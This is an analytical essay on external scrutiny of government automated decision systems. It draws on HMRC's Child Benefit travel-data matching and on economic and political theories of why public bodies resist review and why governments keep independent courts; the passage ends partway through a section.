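# Whether public bodies can be made to submit to external scrutiny of their automated decision systems

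## Automated decisions in government and the four powers a reviewer needs

An automated decision system is software that makes an official decision or materially shapes one. Some systems apply fixed rules that a programmer wrote, while others use machine learning to derive rules from past cases. Public bodies (ministries, agencies, councils, police forces and other organisations that exercise public power) use them to help decide who receives a benefit, whom to investigate and whom to stop at a border. External scrutiny is the examination of such a system by a reviewer whom the public body does not appoint, pay or direct, such as a court, tribunal, auditor, ombudsman, regulator or independent researcher.

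A recent British case shows the steps a reviewer can examine. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents who move abroad usually lose the entitlement, but some never report the move. In August 2025 HMRC began a large search for them in travel records. *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by Parliament's spending auditor, the National Audit Office, traces each step. Airlines send passenger details to the Home Office, the interior ministry, before a flight. Analysts matched these against Child Benefit records and picked out claimants who seemed to have left and not returned (the pilot a year earlier had looked for absences of 12 weeks or more). HMRC made a few quick checks, such as whether the claimant had died, then suspended the payment and posted a letter giving the family a month to prove where it lived.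 Anyone who had flown to a country in the European Economic Area got 14 pages with more than 70 questions. Claimants who did not answer lost the benefit. Those who answered and still lost it could ask HMRC to reconsider, and then appeal.

The travel data were a weak guide to residence. They recorded intended journeys, so a family that cancelled a holiday at the last minute could look like one that had emigrated. They covered only flights, so people who flew out and came home by ferry, or flew from Northern Ireland and returned across the land border, could also appear to have left. In the pilot, experienced staff first searched payroll records for a continuing job in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches. HMRC dropped this check for the rollout because the experienced staff were not yet available and it thought the task too hard for the temporary workers who replaced them. It then opened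 23,794 enquiries. According to a letter from HMRC's chief executive to Parliament's Treasury Committee (Marks, 2026), about 14,400 of the roughly 23,700 enquiries closed by late July 2026 concerned families who were entitled to the money. In Northern Ireland the figure was 744 out of 826, or nine in ten.

An outsider could examine this process at several points. The letter and the appeal show little beyond how HMRC treated one family. The data share's entry in the public Digital Economy Act register, *HMRC ‘Customer Abroad’* (2025), gives a one-sentence purpose and notes that the pilot "now continued as Business as Usual". HMRC had decided to drop the payroll check two months before the start date in that entry, so a reader who relied on the note would have missed the change that mattered most. The internal risk papers revealed more, but getting them took a freedom of information request.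 The investigative news site The Detail reported in *HMRC deemed risk ‘remote’ before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands* that officials had foreseen that the data would wrongly flag some families and had rated the risk "remote" and "tolerable".

The date of the inspection also matters. At the end of November 2025, only 8% of closed cases had been found ineligible. By the following July the figure was 39%, largely because HMRC had cleared the eligible families first. A reviewer who saw only the November figures would have thought the match almost useless.

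### Full and partial automation

HMRC told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making. It said that a member of staff took each decision to suspend a payment, following guidance and allowing for individual circumstances. A good deal of law depends on whether that claim is true. A decision is fully automated when the system makes it without an official's involvement, and partially automated when an official decides after the system supplies a match, score, summary or recommendation.

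UK law gives people stronger protection when a decision is fully automated. Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that, since 5 February 2026, data protection law has given people subject to a significant, solely automated decision the right to information about it, to make representations, to obtain human intervention and to contest the result. Those rights do not extend to a decision with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced the outcome. Australian federal law has instead given stronger protection when a human decides. Its main statute on judicial review, in which a court examines whether an official act is lawful, applies to a "decision", which judges had read as requiring a human mental process. AUSPUBLAW's *The Rise of Automated Decision-Making in the Administrative State* (2021) points out that a decision by software alone might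 therefore escape review under the statute, which would give agencies a reason to automate. The UK rule creates the opposite incentive, to keep an official in the process, at least on paper. Under either rule, a public body can change its legal position by rearranging its workflow, without the person affected noticing any difference.

Canada's federal rules cover both kinds. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system is in scope if it contributes at any point to a decision that may affect someone's rights, privileges or interests, even if an officer makes the final decision. The guide's examples include data matching that gives an officer information from several sources, which is close to what HMRC did. However, the directive does not bind the Canada Revenue Agency, HMRC's nearest counterpart. It also excludes software that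 only applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18, on the ground that this involves no judgement.

That second exclusion is open to doubt. EPIC's *What's in a Name*, an American privacy group's survey of definitions, points out that a less complex system may be just as harmful or inaccurate. An age rule, for example, gives the wrong answer when the recorded date of birth is wrong. This is a good reason to count fixed-rule software too. Richardson (2022), in *Defining and Demystifying Automated Decision Systems*, argues that poor legal definitions let systems evade scrutiny and may cut off legal redress, and cites a New York City task force that tried and failed to write a definition.

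Partial automation also gives the reviewer more to do, because they must examine both how the system reached its output and what the official did with it. It is more common in government than full automation, according to *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (Busuioc, 2020). For Child Benefit, the system's output has been examined fairly thoroughly, but the officials' role is harder to assess. HMRC used temporary staff and opened 5,240 enquiries in its busiest week, which raises the question of how much judgement went into each. The auditors did not look at individual claims, so we cannot tell from their report.

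### What counts as external

Internal control is the checking that a public body does on itself. HMRC's internal audit, finished in December 2025, found that no senior official owned the scheme and that staff had taken key decisions at too low a level without a formal assessment of the risk. Some scholars would put more weight on such controls. AUSPUBLAW's *Regulating Automated Government Decision-Making* (2025) discusses a book by the legal scholar Ng that shifts attention from legal and political accountability towards managerial controls inside agencies. Managers can stop a bad system before it harms anyone, while courts usually act afterwards. But HMRC commissioned its audit after problems had emerged, when claimants, journalists and members of Parliament were already complaining. An organisation that commissions its own review also decides what the review covers.

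A human check on single cases is different again. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. The evidence Green reviews indicates that people do this poorly. Even a careful official who checks one match sees only one family. Only someone who can look across all the Northern Irish matches can see that nine in ten were wrong.

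Some reviewers are independent but have limited powers. A cross-government board, which the Cabinet Office and the Treasury co-chair and which has some members from outside government, recommended the wider rollout based on the pilot. The board was independent of HMRC in the ordinary sense, but its remit did not extend beyond the transfer of data. HMRC had no duty to report later changes in procedure, and the board did not learn that the payroll check had been dropped.

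### Four powers

A reviewer therefore needs powers as well as distance from the body under review. Busuioc starts from a definition by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, in which accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum: the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor "might face consequences". Busuioc counts sanctions and remedial action as consequences, but a reviewer may have the power to impose one without the other. Treating them separately gives four powers: to see the system, to judge it against a standard, to order a change, and to impose a sanction if the body does not comply or has done harm.

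The power to see is limited by the body's own records. The National Audit Office had good access to HMRC, but HMRC could not say how many claimants had received the 14-page letter, because the data were hard to extract. It also could not say how long families had waited on average for their payments to resume.

A reviewer's verdict depends on which standard the reviewer is allowed to apply. HMRC estimated that the first rollout saved £60 million, which looks respectable as fraud control. But the 70-question form failed to meet the commitment to simplicity in HMRC's own Customer Charter. A court would have asked whether the suspensions were lawful.

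The auditors could recommend changes but could not order them. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has stronger powers. The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'* quotes a critic of the scheme as saying that the ICO could order the government to stop. But a reviewer can hold a power for a long time without using it, and the ICO's spokesman replied that it was "considering the information provided".

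Consequences are often mild. In November 2026 the ICO formally reprimanded the Home Office over Helios, a border watchlist system launched in October 2024. According to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Home Office reprimanded over data failings that risked wrongful detention*, a dedicated team had corrected wrong records under the old system. Under Helios users could no longer amend records, and in the first ten days staff sent 87 correction requests to a team that could no longer act on them. The ICO found that the Home Office had broken data protection law and that the failings could have led to wrongful detention at the border. A reprimand records the finding but carries no fine, and this one came more than two years after the launch. By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 claimants, about £63 each, under its own redress policy.

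### The chain of delegation

Reviewers matter because the ordinary line of command gives people higher up a limited view of the work below. In this chain of delegation, voters elect a legislature, which makes the law and holds ministers to account. Ministers direct agencies, and agencies hand the daily work to staff, contractors and software. Those at each level can in principle call the level below to account, but they know less than those below them about what is going on.

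The Child Benefit case shows the gap at nearly every stage. A workshop of operational staff, analysts and policy officials agreed in May 2025 to drop the early payroll check, and no senior forum existed to approve or refuse it. The Home Office searched five years of travel, while the pilot had searched 12 months, and HMRC noticed the difference only after the rollout had started. HMRC realised around mid-October, from the rising number of calls, that it had to act, but the week beginning 20 October was still the busiest for new enquiries. A member of Parliament had to ask on what date HMRC and ministers learned of the wrongful suspensions. Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit* (2026) reproduces the written question and the answer, in which a Treasury minister dates HMRC's own discovery to mid-October.

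Public choice theory studies politics on the assumption that officials and politicians respond to their own incentives, as people in markets do. It suggests that those who hold such information will often have a reason to keep it to themselves. It does not assume that they are corrupt or indifferent to the public.

Even the number of systems is uncertain. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) counts 3,611 entries in the American federal inventory for 2025, up from 710 in 2023, and cites a 2024 report that found 69 active public registers of algorithms worldwide. These figures cover only what governments chose or had to list. Many American entries do not involve decisions about individuals, while simple rule-based software that can stop a benefit may not count as AI. Governments themselves are often unsure how many systems they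 use. The Federal Court of Australia's *The Future of Administrative Discretions* notes that the New South Wales Ombudsman had to commission a report to map the tools in use across that state's public sector.

### Three meanings of submission

Whether outsiders can make a public body submit to scrutiny depends on what "submit" means. The body might let a reviewer see the system, do what the reviewer orders or recommends in the case at hand, or run this system and the next one differently after the reviewer has left. It can do any of these without the others. For example, it can publish a full description of the system and change nothing, or repay a claimant who wins an appeal and keep using the data match that flagged her.

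HMRC has so far granted much of the first two powers. It opened its files to the auditors, though the press obtained the risk papers only through a formal request. It brought back the payroll check and now gives families a month to reply before it suspends anything. In a September 2026 letter, Marks told the Treasury Committee that HMRC intended to implement all the auditors' recommendations, though it was not legally bound to accept any of them. Lasting change is harder to judge. Marks also warned in the letter that savings will fall short of the £350 million forecast in 2024, and that HMRC and the Home Office are considering searching a longer period for people who have left, to limit the shortfall. The longer search period in the first rollout made HMRC more likely to investigate parents over an absence that ended before their child was born. Marks promises a safeguard against that particular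 error.

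## Why public bodies resist outside review

External scrutiny requires one part of government to change what another part does. In their 1977 essay *Can the government regulate itself?*, archived by the journal National Affairs, James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal were pessimistic about whether even an efficient and responsive agency can get results that depend on another agency behaving differently.

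*Differentiating Regulation of Public and Private Institutions* (Koppell, 1998) lists four obstacles to regulating public bodies. The federal government could threaten a private hospital with the loss of Medicare payments, but Veterans Administration hospitals had their own funding, which the health department could not cut. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, was funded by its earnings and bonds. It also had a competing goal, cheap electricity for poor people, and a worse environmental record than most private utilities. The office meant to improve hiring across government had no control over any other agency's budget, staff or structure. An agency under pressure could also look for allies elsewhere in government.

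Koppell objected that all these examples concerned public bodies, so they might only show that regulation is hard. Governments can seldom carry out a threat to cut off a private hospital either, and private companies lobby too. Koppell therefore coded 16 published case studies, eight of public organisations and eight of private ones. Regulators relied on penalties in six of the eight cases in each group. Relations were cooperative in four public cases and two private ones, which could mean that public bodies respond better to regulators or that their regulators have become too lenient. Courts played an active part in four public cases and two private ones, although Wilson and Rachal had expected courts to matter less when both sides were public. Sixteen cases coded by one person cannot settle much, but courts may have been more active in the public cases because people can bring claims about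 their rights against the state that they could not bring against a company.

### Two comparisons of cost

Konisky and Teodoro (2015) turned the argument into a testable theory in *When Governments Regulate Governments*. In their theory, the managers of a regulated organisation comply if complying costs less than the expected cost of breaking the rule. The regulator weighs the downsides of tolerating a violation against those of penalising it, including the risk that the penalty will be overturned.

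The direct cost of complying with a rule, for example by installing a new filter, is the same for a company and a public agency. But a company can usually pass it on to customers, while an agency's managers have to win political support for higher charges or a bigger budget. Konisky and Teodoro count that effort as part of the cost. They also expect the agency to lose less by violating the rule, because it is less likely to be penalized, has no competitors to take its customers, and has a better chance of winning an appeal to a court or a legislature. The Tennessee Valley Authority, for instance, lost a series of court decisions over its Tellico Dam and then obtained an exemption through legislation.

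A regulator has reasons to be lenient with a public agency. The regulator's staff may depend on the agency for services or sympathise with fellow public servants. A fine takes money from the same public that the regulator serves, and the regulator can rarely make a realistic threat to close the agency. Konisky and Teodoro remark that the environmental regulator could hardly put the US Navy out of business.

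The figures in this table are invented, in thousands of pounds, to show how the comparisons work.

| | Company | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cost of complying | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of securing the money | 10 | 60 |
| **Total cost of complying** | **110** | **160** |
| Penalty | 120 | 120 |
| Chance that the penalty survives an appeal | 90% | 50% |
| Lost business or reputation | 30 | 10 |
| **Expected cost of a violation, if penalised** | **138** | **70** |
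| **Regulator's cost of tolerating a violation** | **50** | **50** |
| Regulator's cost of imposing a penalty | 30 | 30 |
| Regulator's expected loss from an appeal | 5 | 25 |
| **Regulator's total cost of penalising** | **35** | **55** |

The company complies because it would lose 110 by complying and 138 by breaking the rule. If it broke the rule anyway, the regulator would penalise it, because the regulator would lose 35 by doing so and 50 by tolerating the violation. The regulator would lose 55 by penalising the agency, so it tolerates the agency's violation. The agency therefore loses only 10, in reputation, by breaking the rule, compared with 160 by complying. Even if the regulator ignored its own losses and penalised every violation, the agency would expect to lose only 70. The penalty would have to exceed 300 for the agency to lose less by complying.

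HMRC seems to have had little incentive to do the payroll check in its Child Benefit search, since the check would have used scarce staff and the compensation was tiny compared with the estimated savings. We do not know whether anyone at HMRC reasoned this way.

### What the pollution records show

To test the theory, Konisky and Teodoro compared public and private organisations that do the same job under the same US environmental law. For the Clean Air Act, they used data from 2000 to 2011 on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals. Governments owned 11% of the power plants and 18% of the hospitals. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they used data from 2010 to 2013 on 4,277 utilities that each served at least 10,000 people. Governments owned nearly nine in ten of these. The analysis accounted for factors including past violations, local income and differences between states.

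Public power plants and hospitals were about 9% more likely than private ones to violate the air rules, and about 20% more likely to be high-priority violators, the category for serious and often persistent failures. Public water utilities had 14% more health violations, such as too much of a contaminant, and 29% more monitoring violations, such as missed samples. Some of these gaps are small in absolute terms. The 9% is about one percentage point, and the 14% is about one extra health violation per utility every 50 years. When Konisky and Teodoro extended the air comparison to all facilities in the federal reporting system, the gap was no longer statistically significant. They attribute this to the larger group's variety, which is plausible, since a city incinerator and an aluminium smelter have little in common.

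The evidence that regulators are lenient with public bodies is weaker. Public facilities that broke the air rules were about 20% less likely to be fined, a statistically significant difference. But they were only 1% less likely to receive any punitive measure, and public water utilities were 3% less likely to face formal enforcement. Either of these two smaller differences could be due to chance. Konisky and Teodoro answer that their data cover almost every facility, so the gaps did exist in those years. That is a fair description of the period, but it gives less support to a theory about why regulators act as they do.

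Later evidence suggests that ownership itself matters. Sorensen Montoya studied municipal water systems that towns sold to private companies and found that the sale led to 1.4 fewer drinking-water violations. Privatisation is a doubtful remedy, though. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*, Konisky warned that it can reduce accountability, and suggested that stronger incentives and practical help for public agencies might work instead. Selling the power to decide who receives a benefit would also be much harder than selling a waterworks.

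*Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership* (2020), a larger study, covers about 317,000 American water systems of all sizes, mostly from 1988 to 2017. Public systems again had more health-related violations than private ones, but they had fewer monitoring and reporting violations, whereas Konisky and Teodoro found more of these among larger public utilities. One possible explanation is that some private operators skip a test when they expect a bad result, because a missed sample costs less to fix than contaminated water. Inspectors' comments in the federal data are consistent with this, since many private systems that missed a sample never sent it in later. If the explanation is correct, public systems look worse partly because they measure more honestly. Comparisons of automated systems would have the same problem, because a department that rechecks a sample of its decisions and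 counts the wrong ones will have a worse record than one that never checks.

### Control of information

A regulator often will not know about every violation, although Konisky and Teodoro assume for simplicity that it does. An older model of bureaucracy, from Niskanen's *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968), suggests why. Niskanen supposes that the head of a bureau wants the largest possible budget, because salary, reputation and power tend to rise with it. The bureau offers the legislature a fixed amount of work for a fixed budget, to take or leave, instead of selling its work by the unit.

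In Niskanen's numerical example, the public values the Qth unit of work at 200 − Q, and Q units cost at least 75Q + 0.25Q² to produce. Q units are therefore worth 200Q − 0.5Q² to the public in total, and the bureau can ask for a budget up to that amount. At about 167 units, this maximum budget equals the minimum cost, 19,444. A competitive industry would produce only 100 units. The bureau therefore produces too much, but it has no waste to hide, and its managers need to know their costs.

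If demand rises so that the Qth unit is worth 400 − Q, the largest budget the bureau can get is 80,000, for 400 units. The work costs at least 70,000, which leaves 10,000 of slack. Niskanen writes that an analyst who looks for this slack "should expect no cooperation from the bureau", which has no incentive to know or reveal its minimum costs.

Niskanen was writing about costs, but his argument extends to error rates. It implies that a public body will keep good records of whatever supports its budget and poor records of the harm its system does. HMRC fits this pattern because it could estimate its savings but not the average wait for payments to resume. An old computer system that makes some data hard to extract would produce the same pattern, so the example is only suggestive.

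Other scholars have narrowed Niskanen's claims. Conybeare, in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, shows that bureaus overproduce in the model only if they can charge their sponsor the full value of every unit. According to *Bureaucracy and Public Economics*, a review of Niskanen's collected work, the 1971 version of the model assumed that sponsors accept or reject a proposal without careful monitoring, and offered no empirical evidence. Niskanen's argument about information depends less on budgets. Miller and Moe describe the bureau's advantage as "an effective monopoly over information about the true costs of supply", which a bureau can have without using it to grow. But a bureau loses much of that advantage once the legislature has an auditor who can inspect the bureau's files, so the model better describes governments with weak auditors.

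### Avoiding blame

Many officials probably care more about staying out of trouble than about getting a larger budget. Research on blame avoidance starts from the observation that people react more strongly to a loss than to a gain of the same size. A fraud system that works well earns its managers little credit, while one that stops payments to thousands of families entitled to them may end their careers. Officials who know of a weakness therefore have a reason to avoid an outside review that would document it, and if the system fails, they have a reason to say that someone or something else made the decision.

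Software makes it easier for public bodies to resist outside review. In *The Machinery of Government*, Huyskes studied automation in Italian public administration between 2022 and 2024. A lawyer in the study said that what might seem like a human error is "hidden behind the system". Huyskes approached 35 people for interviews, many of them in ministries and agencies, and only 14 agreed. When asked whether a particular algorithm was still active, one major agency replied that it "did not use algorithms, only computer systems". Huyskes takes the refusals as evidence of a closed culture. That may be right, but those who refused may have had other reasons. Huyskes had led advocacy work at Privacy Network, the campaign group that was sending these agencies information requests, which could have made some of them wary.

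Officials who buy a scoring system can also blame the supplier for its mistakes. Teodoro, Zhang and Switzer similarly argue in *Private Implementation of Public Policy* that governments can separate a policy from its political consequences when private firms provide the service. Several of Huyskes's interviewees described Italian agencies as heavily dependent on suppliers, who often propose the system.

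The wish to avoid blame does not always lead to secrecy. In 2015 Italy's education ministry used an algorithm to place teachers during a recruitment of about 100,000 people. The algorithm sent many of them far from the schools they had asked for, and in 2019 the courts ruled against the ministry. Three years later Privacy Network asked how the algorithm worked, and the ministry handed over the full documentation, including the code. Huyskes calls this unprecedented in Italy and suggests that the memory of the scandal may have encouraged openness. By then the ministry had taken most of the blame, so it had less to lose. An official might also welcome a review before launch if it is likely to be gentle, because a favourable report is useful protection later. Blame avoidance is therefore a better guide to the kind of review a public body will accept than to whether it will accept one.

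### Money, skill and legitimate secrecy

Some public bodies fail to cooperate because they cannot. Huyskes's interviewees said that administrations often buy software without realising that it contains an algorithm, and that they favour lawyers and economists over computer scientists when hiring. Officials cannot disclose a system that nobody in the office knows about. Konisky and Teodoro partly counter this explanation by arguing that a shortage of money or skill is itself a product of politics, because public managers find it harder to raise funds. Even so, training and extra staff would help a body that lacks expertise but would do little for one whose managers fear exposure.

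Duties that cost almost nothing can help show whether a public body resists review because it lacks resources or because it wants to hide something. The 2020 water study found that public systems were more reliable than private ones at taking and reporting samples, which is cheap, but worse at treating the water properly, which is expensive. That pattern suggests a lack of money more than a wish to hide. In the Child Benefit case, there is evidence for both explanations. A shortage of experienced staff helps to explain the dropped payroll check, but HMRC needed no special skill to publish the risk papers it already had.

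Sometimes the two reasons are hard to separate. European data protection law requires an impact assessment, a written account of the risks, for projects likely to endanger people's rights. Italian agencies have refused to release these assessments, saying they contain personal data. An employee of Italy's data protection authority told Huyskes that the agencies could black out the personal data, and that in many cases they refuse because they never did the assessment. Those agencies have no document to release, and they also have a reason to hide that.

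Secrecy can also be legitimate, especially in fraud detection. A parent who had moved abroad and knew of the 12-week threshold in HMRC's pilot could fly back in the eleventh week to avoid being flagged. This is a good reason to keep the threshold from claimants, but a much weaker one to keep it from an auditor, who can read it in confidence, although every extra reader adds some risk of a leak. It is hardly a reason to withhold the share of flagged families who turned out to be entitled, since that figure would be of little use to a cheat. When a public body cites fraud, it helps to ask whether it has also refused reviewers who must keep the details secret, and whether it is withholding error rates as well as thresholds.

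The law often makes such claims hard to test. In Italy, an administration can refuse to release information if doing so would endanger any of seven public interests, which range from national security to the orderly conduct of inspections. Huyskes points out that the person requesting a document has not seen it and so cannot judge whether the danger is real.

### How public bodies respond to enforcement

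Enforcement does affect public managers, which suggests that they have more to fear from penalties than in the invented example. The economists Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson followed 2,515 large facilities in six American states under the Clean Water Act, month by month from September 1997 to January 2016. Governments owned 1,787 of them, mostly municipal sewage works. Government-owned facilities committed fewer violations after an enforcement action, while private facilities showed no significant response. Earnhart and Jacobson summarise the work in *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, published by IPSR, a research institute at the University of Kansas.

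Their results on leniency are mixed. Municipal sewage works received enforcement actions more often than private facilities did, which does not fit Konisky and Teodoro's theory. Consistent with the theory, other government-owned facilities, such as hospitals and power plants, received less attention than private ones. But these facilities also discharged illegal amounts of pollution less often, so regulators may have had less reason to visit them. The sewage works broke their discharge limits more often than private facilities but were much more diligent about reporting, as public systems were in the 2020 drinking-water study. Earnhart and Jacobson conclude that forces beyond the managers' control affect the discharges.

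Public managers might respond strongly to enforcement even if regulators rarely fine them, because the fine may matter less to them than the other effects of enforcement. Earnhart and Jacobson suggest that non-financial and institutional forces play a part. A formal order can embarrass a mayor, but it can also help a manager who has spent years asking for a new treatment plant and can now tell the council that the law requires one. In the table, suppose an order reduces the agency's difficulty in securing the money from 60 to 10 and raises the damage to its reputation from 10 to 60. The total for complying is then 110 and the total for a penalised violation is 120, so the agency complies even though the fine has not changed.

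Publicity can have an effect too. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023) studied a rule that made American water systems tell their customers about water quality. Violations fell by around 33%. Disclosure itself mattered more than the method, and posting or mailing the information directly added little that they could reliably detect. If a public body expects to escape a fine, publicity may be more effective than a larger fine.

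### From waterworks to software

The percentages from these studies are not a reliable guide to automated systems. Konisky and Teodoro could compare a public hospital with a private one, but HMRC has no private counterpart that decides who is entitled to Child Benefit. Water law also sets a maximum for each contaminant and a sampling frequency, while few laws limit the share of families whose payments a department may wrongly suspend. Without such a limit, a reviewer has to argue about what counts as a violation before arguing about whether one occurred.

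Most of the public bodies in the water data are local utilities, which answer to state and federal regulators. A national tax authority or interior ministry has more powerful allies and is more like the TVA. When Konisky and Teodoro split their results by level of government, public water utilities had more violations at every level, but the enforcement results were mixed. That leaves little direct evidence about how regulators treat central government.

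The problem could be worse for software. A regulator can test tap water without the utility's help, but it usually needs the public body's cooperation to find out how a data match works or how often it is wrong. Violations are therefore less likely to come to light, and the body risks even less by committing them. The people harmed may also have less influence. Everyone in a town drinks the water, including the mayor, while a search for benefit fraud affects a smaller group who may not know that anyone else received the same letter.

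On the other hand, correcting software can be much cheaper than building a treatment plant. HMRC restored its payroll check within months. The larger cost may be the savings a body gives up when its system flags fewer people, which can be big enough to make managers resist even a simple correction. Earnhart and Jacobson's finding is the most encouraging part of the environmental evidence because it suggests that public managers change course when a regulator acts. But those regulators could issue formal orders, so the finding is weaker evidence that managers would respond to reviewers who can only make recommendations.

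## Why governments sometimes accept review that binds them

The environmental regulators could issue formal orders because a legislature had given them that power. Legislatures also create many of the courts, auditors and information commissioners that examine public bodies, and can usually weaken these reviewers by cutting their budgets, narrowing what they may examine or appointing friendlier people. Review is so often unwelcome that it is odd politicians leave reviewers alone as much as they do. Economists and political scientists have studied this puzzle mainly for courts, especially for judicial review of legislation, so their explanations need some adapting to fit a data match run by a tax authority.

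### Courts that make laws last

Landes and Posner (1975), in *The Independent Judiciary in an Interest-Group Perspective*, argue that independent courts help politicians sell legislation. They treat a law that favours an industry as something the industry buys with campaign contributions, votes, promises of future favours and sometimes bribes. In 1938, for example, US airlines obtained a law that limited competition from new entrants. But no contract could stop a later Congress from repealing it, and an industry that fears repeal will offer less for the law.

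Suppose Congress sells dairy farmers a heavy tax on margarine, and a year later the margarine makers offer Congress more to remove it. Repeal is slow, because a new majority has to agree on it. If judges did whatever the current Congress wanted, they could refuse to enforce the tax without waiting for a repeal. Judges who hold office for life and do not depend on the current Congress are more likely to apply the law as the earlier Congress meant it. The dairy farmers know this in advance, so they pay Congress more for the tax.

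The arrangement has a cost, because independent judges may also strike the law down. Let p be the chance in each year that they do so, r the interest rate and n the number of years. A law that an obedient court would certainly enforce for one year is worth 1. A law that independent courts enforce for n years is then worth

Σ (1 − p)^(t+1) / (1 + r)^t, for t from 0 to n − 1.

With p = 0.2 and r = 0.1, the first year contributes 0.80, the second 0.58 and the third 0.42. The total is about 2.8 after ten years and approaches 2.9 if the law never expires. So the dairy farmers would pay nearly three times as much for the lasting law, even with a one-in-five chance each year that the courts will strike it down. At this interest rate, the advantage disappears only when p reaches about 0.48. Landes and Posner think these figures are too low, because a law that survives its first test in court is probably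 safer afterwards.

The risk that a court will strike down a law appears to be small. Landes and Posner counted 97 acts of Congress that the Supreme Court held unconstitutional, in whole or in part, between 1789 and 1972, out of more than 38,000. Even in 1935 and 1936, when the Court was opposing President Roosevelt's New Deal, it struck down only nine of the 1,526 acts passed since 1933. The count gives a major economic programme the same weight as a minor amendment, and it leaves out laws that judges weakened by interpretation, as Landes and Posner acknowledge. It suggests that independent courts do little harm to politicians who sell legislation to interest groups, but it doesn't show whether politicians keep courts independent for that reason. Landes and Posner also tried to explain why the Court struck down more laws in some periods than others, using the judges' age and time in office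 and whether one party controlled both Congress and the presidency, but they called the results inconclusive.

In *Reassessing the role of the independent judiciary in enforcing interest-group bargains*, Boudreaux and Pritchard (1994) object that the theory ignores collective-action problems, in which people fail to provide something that would benefit them all because each prefers to leave the effort to others. Congress as a whole may earn more from future deals if it leaves the courts alone. But a member who pressures judges today keeps all of the reward and bears only a small part of the damage, and a member who plans to retire soon bears even less. They also find that the theory fits the historical record poorly. In their view, the framers of the US Constitution made judges independent to promote sound government. That may well be how judicial independence began, but it does not explain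 why later politicians who cared less about sound government kept it.

Ginsburg (2002), in *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*, adds that courts cannot stop a later legislature from repealing a law, and that the later legislature also controls the judges' salaries and budget. But Ginsburg accepts the argument in one setting, the most relevant here, where a legislature wants to stop an administrative agency from departing from the law. Landes and Posner had also predicted that legislatures would keep judicial review of agencies, because an agency eager to please current politicians might depart from the original bargain.

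Child Benefit fits this version fairly well. Parliament has promised it to families who meet certain conditions, and HMRC runs the scheme while also trying to cut fraud and error. A court that can order HMRC to pay protects that promise. But on this theory, politicians provide such protection because someone with influence wants it. Airlines could lobby for a durable law much more easily than parents whose payments HMRC might one day interrupt because of a travel record.

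### Insurance against losing office

Insurance theory is based on a different motive, fear of what the other party will do when it governs. Ginsburg, building on work by the legal scholar J. Mark Ramseyer, applies the theory to people drafting a new constitution, who do not know whether they will win the first election under it. They will choose judicial review if the probability of losing, multiplied by the expected harm from losing, exceeds the harm they expect from judges who rule against their wishes. Courts also cost much less than a second chamber of the legislature, another form of insurance, because they need only a few judges.

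Stephenson (2003), in *When the Devil Turns …*, extends the idea from the founding of a state to ordinary politics, where competing parties use an independent court to enforce mutual restraint. Stephenson concludes that support for the court lasts only if elections are competitive enough, the judges' doctrine is moderate enough, and the parties are both risk-averse and forward-looking.

Suppose two parties compete for office. Without review, whichever party is in office can use the state against its opponents, for instance by sending tax inspectors to their donors. Review prevents both parties from doing this.

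| Value to a party, per year | In office | Out of office |
|---|---|---|
| Without review | +4 | −6 |
| With review | 0 | 0 |

The loss (6) is larger than the gain (4) because a risk-averse party minds a bad year more than it enjoys an equally good one. Without review, a party that expects to govern half the time can expect 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 = −1 a year, so it accepts review. A party that expects to govern 80% of the time can expect 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = +2, so it refuses. At 60%, the two options are equal.

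Now suppose the judges also start blocking policies that a government was elected to carry out, and whichever party is in office loses 3 a year as a result. The party that governs half the time then loses an average of 1.5 a year with review and 1 without it, so it stops supporting the court.

Patience matters because a party in office can always gain 4 this year by ignoring the court, but will lose an average of 1 in every later year if its opponents respond by ignoring the court too. If the party values each year at 90% of the year before, it counts those future losses as 9, more than the gain of 4, so it obeys. At 70%, it counts them as only about 2.3, so it defies the court.

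The size of the loss can matter as much as the chance of suffering it. If leaving office might lead to prison, raising the loss from 6 to 20, even the party that governs 80% of the time can expect a net loss of 0.8 a year without review, so it accepts review. Many applications of insurance theory measure only how close the elections are and leave out the size of the loss.

Ginsburg tested the insurance theory on 18 countries, using data from Eastern Europe. A rival theory holds that constitution-makers adopt judicial review to reassure small parties that a large one will keep its word. If so, courts should be strongest where one party dominates, because small parties have most to fear there. If constitution-makers adopt review as insurance, courts should be weakest there, because the dominant party expects to govern and wants few limits on its power. Ginsburg found that independent and powerful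 courts were associated with divided or deadlocked politics, as the insurance theory predicts. The sample is small, and countries with several strong parties may differ from their neighbours in other ways that favour courts. Ginsburg made a similar argument about Taiwan, South Korea and Mongolia in *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003).

The chapter *Judges and Politicians* proposes that in regimes between democracy and autocracy, competition instead makes courts less independent, because weak incumbents most need obedient judges. A court willing to disqualify a rival candidate, for example, is most valuable to a government that might lose. In the two-party example, the gain from controlling the court would then rise as the election came closer. Insurance theory therefore seems most reliable in countries where a government cannot use the courts to stay in power.

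### Leaders who need a court's help

Fear of losing and the sale of laws do not explain very well why a government that expects to stay in office would tolerate an active court. Whittington (2005), in *Interpose Your Friendly Hand*, suggests that the court may be useful to such a government because even powerful leaders often cannot get what they want by acting directly. This requires that the judges broadly share the leaders' views and that striking down laws helps the leaders. It often does, because many of the laws in force were made by earlier governments or other authorities.

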